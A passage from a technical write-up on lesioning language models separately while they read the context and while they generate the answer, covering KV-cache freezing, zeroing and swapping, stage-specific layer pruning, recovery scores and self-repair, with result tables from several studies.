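| 8.0 and 3.2 | 83.4 → 83.4 | 69.4 → 69.4 | 84.6 → 69.8 |
| 14.8 and 7.6 | 90.6 → 90.6 | 77.9 → 77.9 | 75.9 → 78.1 |

ARC is multiple-choice, so the answer is usually one letter. The full model processes the whole prompt and probably produces that letter itself, before the narrow decoder runs. That would explain why ARC scores don't drop, and why they agree to the last digit in the two larger pairs. Kim and colleagues suggest instead that the model processes most of the relevant information during prefill. GSM8K is more informative because its solutions average about 120 tokens, nearly all of which come from the narrow decoder. Even there, retraining makes the narrow decoder's effect hard to isolate, and the largest decoder scored higher than its full model.

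With free-form answers, the lesion can change how many tokens the model writes, and therefore how many positions are damaged. When Park and colleagues removed half of Qwen3.6's experts during generation only and used random sampling, the longest tenth of its answers to MATH-500 ran past 13,500 tokens, compared with 6,100 for the intact model. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, the longest tenth reached the limit of 32,768 tokens without stopping. Greedy decoding removes sampling noise, but a damaged model can get stuck when using it, and the scorer will mark an unfinished solution as wrong. Experimenters should therefore report how many outputs hit the limit.

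*LiteStage* (2025), which skips layers during multi-stage reasoning, found that stopping generation early removed up to 82.5% of the decoding steps on StrategyQA, a question-answering test, while accuracy stayed about the same in most cases. Much of the removed text evidently contributed little to the answer.

Scoring a fixed answer avoids these problems and can detect smaller effects. When Wang and colleagues halved Qwen3's experts at prompt tokens, the loss on the intact model's own answers rose by 1.42 nats, and 200 questions were enough to detect the rise. F1 changed by −1.06 points in the same run, with an interval from −4.41 to +2.33, so the effect on F1 could have been zero. The loss measure works just as well for an answer-only lesion.

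The drawback of a fixed answer is that the model receives the correct earlier tokens at each step. If those tokens include the written working for the eggs problem, a lesioned model that cannot subtract may still score well on the final 18 by copying it from the working. A test of subtraction should score only the first 18, or have the answer directly follow the prompt.

If the question comes after the boundary, a drop in performance could mean that the lesioned model misread the question. For a study of answering, the safer default is to encode the question cleanly and set $b = N$. Running both versions shows how much the damaged reading of the question lowers performance. Placing the question after the boundary does make it possible to reuse a single clean cache of the passage for any number of questions.

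### Checks before trusting a result

Most mistakes in this procedure produce plausible numbers instead of an error message. The following checks catch the common ones. $T$ counts every generated token, including a stop token.

| Check | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Set the lesion's size to zero, or give it an empty list of heads or layers | The same tokens and scores as the intact run |
| Score one fixed answer with the stored cache and again in the masked single pass | The same log-probabilities, apart from rounding |
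| In the masked pass, compare all activations before $b$ with those of an intact pass over the same text | A difference of exactly zero in every layer |
| Count the positions at which the lesion acts | $N - b + T$ in each lesioned layer |
| Run two different lesions from the same stored cache, in both orders | The same results in either order |
| Apply an extreme lesion, such as zeroing every layer's additions | A clearly different output |

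The count covers the $N - b + 1$ prompt positions from the boundary onward and the first $T - 1$ generated tokens, since the model never processes the last one. For the eggs problem with $b = N$, a model that writes "18" and then a stop token should trigger the lesion twice. A count of one means the lesion started one token late. If the scores with and without the cache disagree, a common cause is that the software restarted its position numbers at the boundary.

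Exact equality is realistic only when both runs perform the same arithmetic in the same order. Processing the prompt in different chunks or batches changes the rounding, and a tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. The outputs then diverge over a long chain of thought. Park and colleagues saw enough variation of this kind that they averaged every score over three runs. Comparing log-probabilities is a better check than comparing generated text.

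Some lesions can be implemented in two ways, which allows one more check. Park and colleagues could either delete experts from the model or leave them in place and prevent the model from selecting them. The two versions are mathematically equivalent, so any difference in their results points to a bug.

### PDTrim's search for separate lesions

*PDTrim* separately chooses which layers to remove for prefill and which to remove for decode. Zhang and colleagues designed it for systems that run the two stages on different machines.

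1. It measures each layer's redundancy as the cosine similarity between the vector that enters the layer and the vector that leaves it, $r_i = \cos(h_{i-1}, h_i)$. A value near 1 means that the layer barely changes the vector's direction. The most redundant layers fill the first half of the removal list.
2. Among the other layers, it looks for neighbouring pairs that a single layer could replace. The score for a pair is $d_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\cos(h_{i-1}, h_{i+1}) + \max(r_i, r_{i+1})\big]$, and a pair qualifies at 0.95. One layer of the pair is then trained to do the work of both, which counts as one removal. The best pairs fill the rest of the list, and redundant single layers make up any shortfall.
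3. It improves the list by simulated annealing. Each step swaps a random item on the list for one outside it and measures accuracy on 256 questions from PIQA and MMLU. The search always accepts an improvement, and accepts a loss of $\Delta f$ with probability $e^{-\Delta f / T}$. The temperature $T$ (here not a token count) falls from 15 to 0.05 by a factor of 0.85 per step, which takes 36 steps.
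4. It goes through the final list and tests each removal in decode only, with the layer restored in prefill. If that raises accuracy on the same questions by more than 3%, the layer stays in prefill. Otherwise, both stages lose it.

The last step ensures that prefill keeps every layer that decode keeps, so no active layer lacks a cache. *PDTrim* therefore never tests removing a layer from prefill alone, and could not identify a layer that matters only for answering. Zhang and colleagues argue that prefill is the more sensitive stage, which is in tension with the fact that He and colleagues succeeded in pruning only prefill.

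With about a quarter of its parameters removed, LLaMA2-13B averaged 47.31 over eight benchmarks when both stages lost the same layers and 49.50 when the layers were chosen separately for each stage. The intact model averaged 55.29. Choosing separately improved all eight scores, by between 0.40 points on WNLI and 5.76 on ARC-Easy. Zhang and colleagues also added their stage-specific scheme to two older pruning methods, which raised those methods' averages by 1.9 to 4.5 points across four models.

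The gain of 2.19 points is the benefit of restoring some layers during prefill while decode still lacks them. These figures do not show how much an answer-only lesion would reduce performance, because the separate condition removes some layers from both stages and no run removes the whole list from decode alone. The source of the gain is also uncertain. The benchmarks are mostly multiple choice, so if prefill also produced the first answer token, the restored layers may have helped compute the answer as well as encode the question.

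*PDTrim* includes one lesion that acts only during decoding, on the cache instead of the layers. Prefill runs normally, but in selected layers the generated tokens can read only the beginning and end of the prompt. On five question-answering and summarisation datasets, this lowered LLaMA3.1-8B's average score from 53.23 to 52.91. The small loss is unsurprising, because the method selects layers whose heads already attend mostly to those parts.

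### Lesioning chosen heads at the answer

The clearest answer-only lesions come from a study of counting. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) hid short records in passages of about 10,000 tokens and asked how many there were. They first looked for attention heads that attended strongly and evenly to the records from the final prompt token. They then disabled these heads at that token only, on prompts they had not used to select them, and measured the change in the model's count as a share of the true count.

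| Model, answering directly | Selected heads disabled | Random heads from the same layers disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (32 heads) | 54.5% | 4.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B (6 heads) | 24.7% | 6.0% |

The stored records were untouched, so damage to them cannot explain the change. But these heads fetch information from the cache, so the result shows a failure to *retrieve* the records at answer time. It does not show that the model lost the ability to add them up.

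Shan and colleagues also let the models reason in writing by listing the records one by one. The lesion covered heads that attend to the next record on the list, and it lasted from a chosen point in the list to the end. The failure rate on the next item rose by 60 percentage points in Qwen and 80 in Gemma, compared with 10 and 6.7 for random heads. The failure rate on the final count rose by 100 points in both models for the selected heads, and by 36.7 points in Qwen and 56.7 in Gemma for random heads. A lesion that has little effect on one step can cause many failures over a long answer, so a random control has to run for as long as the targeted lesion does.

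### What a drop does and does not establish

If accuracy falls with a clean cache, and falls more than it does under a matched random lesion, the model uses the lesioned part at the answer positions. That use could be inference, but it could also be retrieval, formatting or ending the answer at the right point.

A result from Park and colleagues is a reason for some caution even here. They removed half the experts from Gemma 4 using a criterion called EAN. On GSM8K, the intact model scored 0.971 and the model lesioned at every position scored 0.816. Lesioning only the answer positions lowered the score to 0.173, and a typical output ran to the length limit. Less damage produced a much worse result, so combining a clean cache with a damaged decoder must itself have done harm.

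The absence of a drop is weaker evidence, because other components may compensate, the lesion may be too small, or the clean cache may already contain the inference the lesion was meant to disrupt. The result also depends on which components are removed. Using a different criterion, Park and colleagues removed the half of Qwen3.6's experts that seemed least important, during generation only, and GSM8K accuracy barely moved, from 0.962 to 0.959. When they removed three quarters of the experts instead, accuracy fell to 0.867, so experts do play a part in solving word problems once the model has read them.

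## Damaging only the context and answering with an intact model

In the context-only lesion, $D(q, E'(c))$, the lesioned model processes everything before the boundary, and the intact model answers from the damaged cache. If accuracy falls, the fault began in the context, because every component works normally at the answer positions. But a damaged cache may hold wrong information or lack entries, and models work far better with wrong information than with missing entries.

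### The procedure and its variants

1. Switch the lesion on, run positions 1 to $b-1$, and store the cache.
2. Switch the lesion off.
3. Process positions $b$ to $N$ from the stored cache and generate the answer as usual.

The lesion always covers $b-1$ positions, so its dose does not grow with the length of the answer. Intact layers compute the new cache entries, although they may by then be using wrong information.

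A layer's output at a context position can affect the answer only through the keys and values of the layers above it. Skipping the last layer at those positions should therefore change nothing, which makes it a useful test of the code. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories*, skipped single layers of Qwen3-8B-Base at prompt positions only, and the change in loss for the last layer was exactly zero. Comparing layers is also harder because a late lesion has fewer routes to the answer than an early one, regardless of what the layers compute.

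An experimenter can damage the context in several ways besides running an ordinary lesion during prefill. Here $h_i^{(k)}$ is the vector at context position $i$ after layer $k$.

- Freezing sets $h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(k)}$ for every layer $\ell$ above $k$. The higher layers still compute keys and values with their own matrices, but from layer $k$'s output. This is the same as skipping every layer above $k$ at context positions.
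- Noise replaces $h_i^{(k)}$ with a random vector, and the higher layers continue from there.
- A swap replaces vectors or cache entries with those from another prompt.
- Removal deletes cache entries or sets them to zero.

Freezing keeps the content of the context but stops its processing. Noise destroys the content above layer $k$, while a swap substitutes content that is well formed but wrong.

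### Separate gates for reading and answering

Prefill-Only Pruning, the method of He and colleagues, began with an estimate of how much each layer matters at each stage. They multiplied both of a layer's additions to the residual stream by a gate $g_l$. At $g_l = 1$ the layer works normally, and at $g_l = 0$ the model skips it. The layer's importance is the average rise in the loss $\mathcal{L}$ when the gate closes, which a second-order Taylor expansion around $g_l = 1$ approximates:

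$$I_l = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(0) - \mathcal{L}(1)\big] \approx \mathbb{E}\big[\tfrac{1}{2}\mathcal{L}''(1) - \mathcal{L}'(1)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is a function of the gate's value, and the primes mark its first and second derivatives.

Second derivatives are expensive, so He and colleagues computed the loss on responses sampled from the model itself. On such responses the first derivative averages zero, and the expected second derivative equals the expected square of the first. They then dropped the constant factor and gave each stage its own gate:

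$$\tilde{I}_l^{\text{prefill}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial g_l^{\text{prefill}}}\right)^2\right], \qquad \tilde{I}_l^{\text{decode}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial g_l^{\text{decode}}}\right)^2\right]$$

The prefill gate covers every prompt token except the last, and the loss counts only response tokens. One forward and one backward pass per sample give both scores for every layer.

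In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B, most layers mattered more for decode than for prefill. Decode importance rose with depth and was extremely high in the final layers. Prefill importance was moderate in the first layers, declined through the middle and fell close to zero in the final layers.

These scores come from slopes at $g_l = 1$, so they better describe a slight weakening of one layer than the removal of a dozen. Ma and colleagues removed layers one at a time and found much the same pattern. For 34 of the first 35 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base, skipping the layer at generated tokens raised the loss more than skipping it at prompt tokens. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports a similar result for Llama 3.1 70B on GSM8K. Skipping a layer in the second half of that model strongly affected predictions overall but hardly affected those at later positions.

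### Removing a third of the layers from the context

He and colleagues used the gate scores to choose roughly the last third of the layers to remove when processing the context. The table gives scores for the intact model and the model with the context-only lesion. The first four tests are multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense, and MultiFieldQA asks questions about one long document.

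| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.33 → 67.43 | 74.95 → 75.05 | 71.46 → 71.37 |
| HellaSwag | 79.50 → 78.29 | 76.60 → 76.44 | 81.96 → 81.96 |
| WinoGrande | 74.40 → 73.40 | 73.72 → 73.88 | 74.35 → 74.59 |
| PIQA | 81.12 → 80.36 | 79.92 → 80.14 | 78.07 → 79.76 |
| GSM8K | 79.68 → 77.26 | 81.50 → 80.21 | 73.62 → 73.16 |
| HumanEval | 68.29 → 64.63 | 92.07 → 89.63 | 82.32 → 81.10 |
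| MultiFieldQA | 54.57 → 52.88 | 53.53 → 52.34 | 55.90 → 57.33 |
| HotpotQA | 55.66 → 53.48 | 65.49 → 63.13 | 59.62 → 59.11 |
| Average, with four image tests for Qwen and Gemma | 70.19 → 68.47 | 74.00 → 73.16 | 63.07 → 62.95 |

The largest losses were 3.66 points for Llama on HumanEval and 3.31 for Gemma on TextVQA, a test of reading text in images. He et al. contrast these results with ShortGPT, an older method that removes layers at every position. Llama scored 0.38 on GSM8K after ShortGPT removed a quarter of its layers. ShortGPT also uses a different rule to choose which layers to remove, so the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of removing them at every position.

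A better comparison varies which layers are lesioned while keeping the lesion in the context. He and colleagues did this in Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 36 layers, and left decoding intact in every condition.

| Layers skipped at context positions | GSM8K | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.50 | 65.49 |
| Last third | 80.21 | 63.13 |
| Every third layer | 56.48 | 6.81 |
| First third | 0.15 | 0.00 |

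When the first third of the layers was skipped only while reading the context, the model could answer almost nothing, although every layer still worked when it computed the answer. This damage alone was enough to reduce the GSM8K score to zero. Removing the same layers at every position would have caused the same collapse, so that result would not show that early layers do arithmetic, though they may.

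Each of these lesions skips 12 layers, but they do not damage the cache equally. Skipping layers 25 to 36 alters the entries in 11 layers (26 to 36), while skipping layers 1 to 12 alters those in 35 (2 to 36). Early layers could therefore look essential partly because all later layers depend on them. However, skipping every third layer also alters the entries in nearly all layers, and the model still solved more than half of the GSM8K problems, so this dependence cannot explain the whole difference.

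### How much of the depth the context needs

He and colleagues also varied how many of the last layers they skipped, again in Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Share of layers skipped, counting from the last | GSM8K | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81.50 | 65.49 |
| 20% | 83.09 | 65.46 |
| 25% | 82.34 | 65.81 |
| 33% | 80.21 | 63.13 |
| 40% | 80.82 | 61.69 |
| 50% | 78.54 | 34.69 |
| 60% | 38.51 | 5.45 |

They suggest that mild pruning may filter out noise in the deep layers, but gains of one or two points could easily be chance. In the 50% row, the same lesion lowered the score by about 3 points on GSM8K word problems and 31 on HotpotQA, so an experimenter who used only one of these benchmarks would decide whether the model could still read based on which one they chose.

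A word problem is short, and the intact model can restate its numbers while writing the solution. HotpotQA depends much more on finding facts in a long context, and retrieval seems to fail first. *RidgeFill* (Johnston and Smith, 2026) tested retrieval by hiding facts in prompts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. With the last third of the layers skipped for the context, Llama-3.1-8B scored 94.1 instead of 99.8, while Qwen3-8B scored 98.7 with or without the lesion.

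This damage can have almost no effect on average loss. When Johnston and Smith froze the context of Qwen3-8B after 13 of its 36 layers, keeping the last 4,096 prompt tokens intact, the loss on text that the model could not copy rose by only 0.026 nats, but retrieval from the frozen part fell from 98.7 to 44.0. Most words in a document are predictable from the text just before them, so the loss on them depends little on the state of the distant context.

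Exact copying is especially fragile because every token has to be right. If each of $n$ tokens fails independently with probability $\eta$, the whole string fails with probability $1-(1-\eta)^n$. When $\eta$ is 3%, about 46% of 20-token strings fail. Ma and colleagues saw this fragility in GLM-5.3-Flash, which has 45 layers. Freezing the context after 27 layers raised the loss by just 0.045 nats, but the number of long identifiers the model copied correctly fell from 595 to 269. When they froze it after 31 layers, the model copied 530 correctly.

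Retraining moves the limit only somewhat. *SwiftKV* (2024) trains a model to build its later layers' cache from an earlier layer's output, and reports that quality drops quickly once more than half the layers get their cache this way. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 7% of its accuracy when 62.5% of its layers did.

### Freezing, scrambling and swapping the context

Two years before Prefill-Only Pruning, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) found in *Attend First, Consolidate Later* that models need little from the upper layers of earlier tokens. They tested Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B on naming capitals, answering questions about a paragraph (SQuAD) and summarising news. For arithmetic, they used Llemma-7B, a model tuned for mathematics.

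Their manipulations covered every token before the current one. With a one-token answer, this damages only the context. In a longer answer, it also damages the tokens the model has already written, so results from the summaries and longer SQuAD answers are less clear evidence about reading the context.

The experiments used two kinds of noise besides freezing. "Shuffle" puts the components of each vector in a random order, and "random" replaces the vector with random numbers scaled to the same length. Both preserve the vector's size and destroy its content. Freezing tests whether the context needs further processing above layer $k$. With noise, the only usable information about the prompt above layer $k$ is what the answer position has already collected, so this tests whether that position still needs to read the context there.

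On the capitals task, all three models matched their normal accuracy when the freeze covered roughly the top half of the layers, or when noise entered in the top 30%. In almost every case, accuracy was close to chance for manipulations at or below a critical layer and rose sharply for those above it. This layer ranged from layer 8 (Llama2-7B, freeze) to layer 25 (Yi, shuffle).

The arithmetic test used sums such as "1+2=" and "1+2+3=", with single-digit numbers and answers. Freezing the top half did no harm here either, but the model tolerated noise only in about the top 10% of its layers, and its accuracy improved gradually instead of jumping. These results suggest that the model has encoded the numbers by the middle of the network and that the answer position keeps reading them until almost the last layer. Consistent with this, when Ben-Artzy and Schwartz removed attention from some layer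 upward, accuracy on sums fell to chance whichever layer they started from. However, this test also disables attention at the answer position, so it is not a context-only lesion.

The results on SQuAD varied more between models. Llama2-7B withstood freezing from about layer 18 and Yi from layer 25, but Mistral reached its normal score only when the freeze began after 30 of its 32 layers.

The swap is the most direct demonstration of misreading. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz asked a model for the capital of Italy and replaced the vector for "Italy" at one layer with the vector for "France" from the same layer of another prompt. When they made the swap below a clear transition point, the model answered "Paris". When they made it in the top third of the layers, the model still answered "Rome". The "Paris" runs are a real example of the hypothetical lesion that turned 48 eggs into 43. The computation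 at the answer positions was correct, but its input was wrong, so it produced the predictable wrong answer.

A "Rome" answer shows that the information had left the position of "Italy" by that layer. It may not have reached the answer position, because tokens in between could have stored it. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) shows that even meaningless tokens can hold such information. In an addition task with 100 dots before the answer, the paper replaced the cache at the dots alone with entries from a prompt about a different fact. The other prompt's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among the model's candidate outputs. On a second task, most changes spoiled the original answer without producing the other prompt's answer, so a swap can damage reading even when the predicted error does not appear.

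### Missing entries are a different lesion

He and colleagues normally recalculated the keys and values of the skipped layers. In one variant they left them out, so in the last third of the layers the answer positions could attend only to the last prompt token and the generated text. Scores fell to 2.05 on GSM8K and 1.18 on HotpotQA, compared with 80.21 and 63.13 when the keys and values were present but came from the wrong depth.

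Those entries were far from accurate. The vectors entering the deep layers had a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the normal ones, and the similarity of the stored values fell as low as 0.46. But the attention output at the answer positions kept a similarity above 0.96. One possible explanation, given by He and colleagues, is that averaging over many positions smooths out the errors. Another is that the answer positions hardly read the prompt at that depth. *Shallow Prefill, Deep Decoding* (Oh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) found that generated tokens in Llama-3.1-8B attend strongly to the prompt in the middle layers and much less in the upper ones.

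If the upper layers read so little, it may seem odd that deleting the entries is so destructive. The form of attention offers a reason. Let $s_j$ be the score of position $j$, let $A$ be the positions from the boundary onward, and let $n$ be the number of context positions. Deleting the context entries gives the first output below, and setting their keys and values to zero gives the second:

$$o_{\text{deleted}} = \frac{\sum_{j \in A} e^{s_j} v_j}{\sum_{j \in A} e^{s_j}}, \qquad o_{\text{zeroed}} = \frac{\sum_{j \in A} e^{s_j} v_j}{n + \sum_{j \in A} e^{s_j}}$$

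After deletion, the remaining positions share all the attention. The last prompt token can then attend only to itself, so its attention output is its own value at full weight. A zeroed position has a key that scores 0, which adds $e^0 = 1$ to the denominator, and a value that adds nothing to the numerator, so a long zeroed prompt can shrink the output towards zero. Both methods produce unusual attention outputs even if the model didn't need the missing content.

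Oh and colleagues provide evidence that the content of the missing entries is often dispensable. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with all prompt entries removed from the cache in the top quarter of its layers. It averaged 49.1 over 11 benchmarks, compared with 51.4 for a model with the same training and a full cache. Restoring the entries of one token, the marker that opens every text, raised the average to 51.2. That marker carries no information about the prompt, but attention heads can put excess weight on it. The model may also have learned during fine-tuning to gather what it needed in the lower layers, so the result doesn't show that a model without this fine-tuning would recover in the same way.

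If the model isn't retrained, missing entries raise its loss more than frozen ones do, even when much of the prompt is intact. Johnston and Smith kept the last 4,096 prompt tokens clean and damaged the rest of the context above layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B. Frozen entries raised the loss by 0.406 nats, and missing entries raised it by 1.225.

### Replacing the cache partway through an answer

Bannihatti Kumar, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Prompt KV Cache*, directly compared missing content with missing entries. Their experiment has two settings. The first is the layer cutoff $L$. Every layer from $L$ upward loses its prompt entries, while the layers below keep the real prompt throughout. The second is the onset $W$, the number of tokens the model generates from the true cache before the splice, after which it continues with the replacement.

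One replacement cache was all zeros. Another, the filler cache, came from a prompt with the same chat template and number of tokens, but with the user's text replaced by repetitions of "a". It has the form of a normal cache but none of the problem's content. The rest came from other programming problems.

On GSM8K, intact Qwen3-4B solved 90 of 100 problems. With the splice at the start of decoding, the scores were:

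| Layer cutoff (of 36 layers) | Zeroed cache | Filler cache |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | about 90% | about 90% |
| 30 | 48% | 88% |

At cutoff 30, the top six layers lost all information about the problem under both replacements. Loss of content can therefore explain at most the drop from 90% to 88%, which could easily be chance with 100 problems. The other 40 points came from the absence of a normal-looking cache. With zeros alone, the result would have looked like strong evidence that the top layers must read the problem.

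At cutoff 27, zeroing left only 1% of answers correct, and the sample outputs show that zeros and filler cause different failures. One problem asked for the price of a $100 dog grooming after a 30% discount. With zeros, the model repeated the word "dog" endlessly. With filler, it wrote a fluent solution but used a 10% discount and answered $90. In another solution, it kept the numbers but changed the characters' names. The repeated word is a breakdown in generation and doesn't show how well the model had read the problem. The wrong discount looks much more like misreading, but a scorer marks both answers wrong.

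Accuracy was higher when the splice came later. At cutoff 27, the model reached 87% accuracy with the filler cache if it had written 25 tokens before the splice, but with the zeroed cache it needed to write about 170 first. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues interpret this to mean that the prompt's cache becomes dispensable during decoding, possibly because the solution by then repeats the facts it needs. But many solutions may be almost finished by 170 tokens, so a late splice could do little damage. The GSM8K solutions in Kim and colleagues' experiments averaged only about 120 tokens.

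Filler did better than zeros in all four models they tested and on two programming tests. From this they conclude that the upper layers need the prompt's form but not its content. The experiment does not identify which part of the form matters. It could be the template, the number of positions, or just the opening token, as the results of Oh and colleagues would suggest. Restoring only the first token's entries in the zeroed cache would be a simple test of the last possibility.

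In the lower layers, cached content from another problem did more harm than filler. Qwen3-4B was asked to sort points by their distance from the origin using merge sort, and the other cache was spliced in after 15 tokens with the cutoff at layer 12. With a cache from a problem about sorting email addresses with bubble sort, the model wrote a function with the right name that bubble-sorted email domains. With a cache from a problem about prime numbers, it wrote a search for primes, still under the name of the sorting function. Another prompt's cache thus removes the correct content and adds misleading content, and only a comparison with filler can separate the two effects.

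### Early and late layers compared

In all these studies, processing the context requires the early layers but not all of the late ones. How many late layers can be lost depends on what the lesion leaves behind. The last column gives the approximate share of layers, counting from the top, that a lesion could cover with accuracy staying within about four points of normal.

| Lesion above the cutoff | What the answer can still read there | Task | Share of layers |
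|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz | Content from the cutoff layer | Capitals, short sums | 50% |
| Skipped layers, He and colleagues | Content from the cutoff layer | GSM8K | 50% |
| Skipped layers, He and colleagues | Content from the cutoff layer | HotpotQA | 40% |
| Noise, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz | Nothing useful | Capitals | 30% |
| Noise, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz | Nothing useful | Short sums | 10% |
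| Filler cache, Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues | Template without the problem | GSM8K | 17% |
| Zeroed cache, Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues | Nothing | GSM8K | 8% |

The models and tasks differ, so small differences between rows mean little. The order of the rows makes sense, though, because models usually finish encoding the context well before the answer positions finish reading it. A lesion in the upper layers of the context may therefore do little harm if it only stops further processing, but a great deal if it erases what is already stored.

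These three studies tested models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, mostly on short problems, factual questions and small programs. Ma and colleagues extended the pattern to hybrid models of 30 to 320 billion parameters, in which most layers store a fixed-size summary of the text instead of a key and value for each token. They froze the context at 63% to 89% of the depth, which changed the models' predictions by less than 0.1 nats per token. Predicting the next token from the same depth, without the remaining layers, changed them by 6.8 to 11.1 nats.

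The safe cutoff varied widely even among these larger models. By Ma and colleagues' criteria for loss and copying, Kimi-Linear could skip 8 of its 27 layers in the context, and Nemotron-3.5-Super only 10 of 88. An experimenter who lesions a late layer at every position therefore cannot assume that the lesion leaves reading of the context intact, and has to find that model's cutoff on a task that requires retrieval.

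## When mixing clean and damaged states creates its own errors

The answer-only and context-only lesions both mix clean and damaged activations. The mismatch can cause errors that neither a healthy nor a fully damaged model would make. For example, Gemma 4's performance on GSM8K collapsed when the cache was clean but the answer positions were damaged.

### Why a clean cache can fail a damaged reader

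Attention measures how well a query $q$ matches a key $k$ by their dot product, $q^{\top}k$. Suppose a lesion rotates every query and every key by the same rotation $R$. The full lesion leaves the scores unchanged, because $(Rq)^{\top}(Rk) = q^{\top}k$. With a clean cache, only the query is rotated, so the score becomes $(Rq)^{\top}k$. If $R$ is a quarter turn, a query and key that matched perfectly now score zero. Real lesions are not exact rotations, but they cause a milder form of this error whenever they move queries and keys together.

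Differences in vector length can also cause errors. A clean value of normal length will dominate a damaged residual stream that has shrunk and barely affect one that has grown.

Cached entries also depend on everything that came before them. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *KVEraser*, hid two different numbers under the same name in 1,000 to 32,000 tokens of filler, ran Qwen3-8B over the text, and tried to delete the earlier number from the cache. Removing its entries and closing the gap did not work reliably, because the model had computed all the later entries from text that included the deleted number. Recomputing 15% of the later entries was not enough either, but recomputing all of them was.

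An experimenter who pastes in a clean entry from late in a prompt also pastes in whatever the intact model had gathered there from the clean text that came before. Correct answers also don't show that a cache matches the intact model's. Li and colleagues trained a small module to write artificial entries in place of the deleted ones, and the model then answered almost perfectly even though every later entry was still contaminated.

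### A repair that made things worse

Wang and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to repair the damage from halving the experts at prompt tokens. They overwrote the keys and values at each model's sensitive positions (the first 32 tokens in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and the last 8 in Qwen3) with clean ones and left the rest damaged. To score a repair, they used the average loss $L$ on the intact model's own answers:

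$$R = \frac{L_{\text{lesioned}} - L_{\text{repaired}}}{L_{\text{lesioned}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

| Condition (200 questions per model) | DeepSeek loss | DeepSeek recovery | Qwen3 loss | Qwen3 recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1.10 | 100% | 0.22 | 100% |
| Half the experts at every prompt token | 2.64 | 0% | 1.64 | 0% |
| Sensitive tokens keep all their experts | 2.31 | 22% | 0.95 | 49% |
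| Sensitive tokens get clean keys and values | 2.35 | 19% | 6.68 | −353% |

The two repairs are nearly equivalent in DeepSeek because its sensitive tokens come at the start of the prompt. No damaged tokens precede them, so they compute the same entries as in a clean run if they keep all their experts. In Qwen3, the sensitive tokens come after the damaged documents. Even with all their experts, they compute their entries from the damaged text, whereas the pasted entries came from a run in which the documents were clean. The last prompt token, still missing some of its experts, then predicted the first answer word while attending to those entries.

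A bug is unlikely, because Wang and colleagues reproduced the undamaged model exactly on small models of the same architectures when they cleaned the keys and values at every prompt position and kept the last position intact. The damaged documents probably don't explain everything, since cleaning only Qwen3's first token, which has nothing before it, gave a recovery of −17%, with an interval that just reaches zero. Changes in length look too small to explain much, as halving the experts shortened the vectors at the last eight tokens by 8.3% on average. A change in the direction of the keys and queries is a more plausible explanation, but average lengths would not show one.

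Repairing layers instead of positions also sometimes increased the damage. With Qwen3's last eight tokens cut to 2 experts, Wang and colleagues restored all the experts in four neighbouring layers at a time and measured the share of the damage that remained, $100\% - R$. Restoring layers 20–23 or 24–27 left 46%, but restoring layers 0–3 left 120% and restoring layers 44–47 left 113%. Putting the clean state back in layers 8–11 left 126%. Restoring the experts in layers 0–3 hurt only while the layers above were still damaged, so the result doesn't show that those experts do harm in the intact model.

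### What a recovery score can mean

$R$ is negative when the repaired model does worse than the lesioned one, and above 100% when it does better than the intact one. The formula for $R$ also works for F1. DeepSeek's F1 fell from 49.2 to 38.9 under the lesion and rose to 50.7 when the first 32 tokens kept their experts, a recovery of 115%.

The score also becomes unstable when the lesion did little damage, because the denominator is close to zero. Qwen3's F1 fell only from 67.1 to 66.0 under the lesion, and the clean keys and values lowered it further to 52.9, which gives a "recovery" of about −1,190%. Reporting the raw scores is better in such cases.

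A few prompts can also dominate an average. Leaving random tokens intact in Qwen3 gave a recovery of −14%, but the median was +3% among the 78 questions where the lesion had clearly raised the loss.

The restored entries may be important even when the score is low or negative. If their content adds 40 points of recovery and the mismatch subtracts 30, the score is 10. For this reason, Wang and colleagues report their mixed conditions but do not treat them as evidence about what the sensitive tokens carry.

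### Later layers can hide the damage

Unlike mixed states, which exaggerate damage, self-repair conceals it, because later components change what they do after a lesion and make up for part of the loss. Kevin Wang and colleagues (2022) found this in GPT-2 Small and called it backup behaviour. When they disabled the attention heads that copy a name into the answer, other heads took over.

*The Hydra Effect* found the same pattern in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. After the loss of attention layer 18, for instance, layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Some late feed-forward layers normally lower the score of the model's top-ranked word, and they lowered it less. The model was trained without randomly switching parts off, so such training does not explain the compensation.

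Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect, $\mathrm{DE}$, is the amount its output adds to the score of the correct next token without help from later components. They defined

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$, and the lesion measures less than half of the head's contribution. Self-repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it overshot, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

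Part of it needs no active component at all. Before computing its scores, the model divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to the vector's length. A lesion that shortens the vector changes this factor to a smaller $S'$, which amplifies everything that remains. For a head in the last layer,

$$\Delta\text{score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

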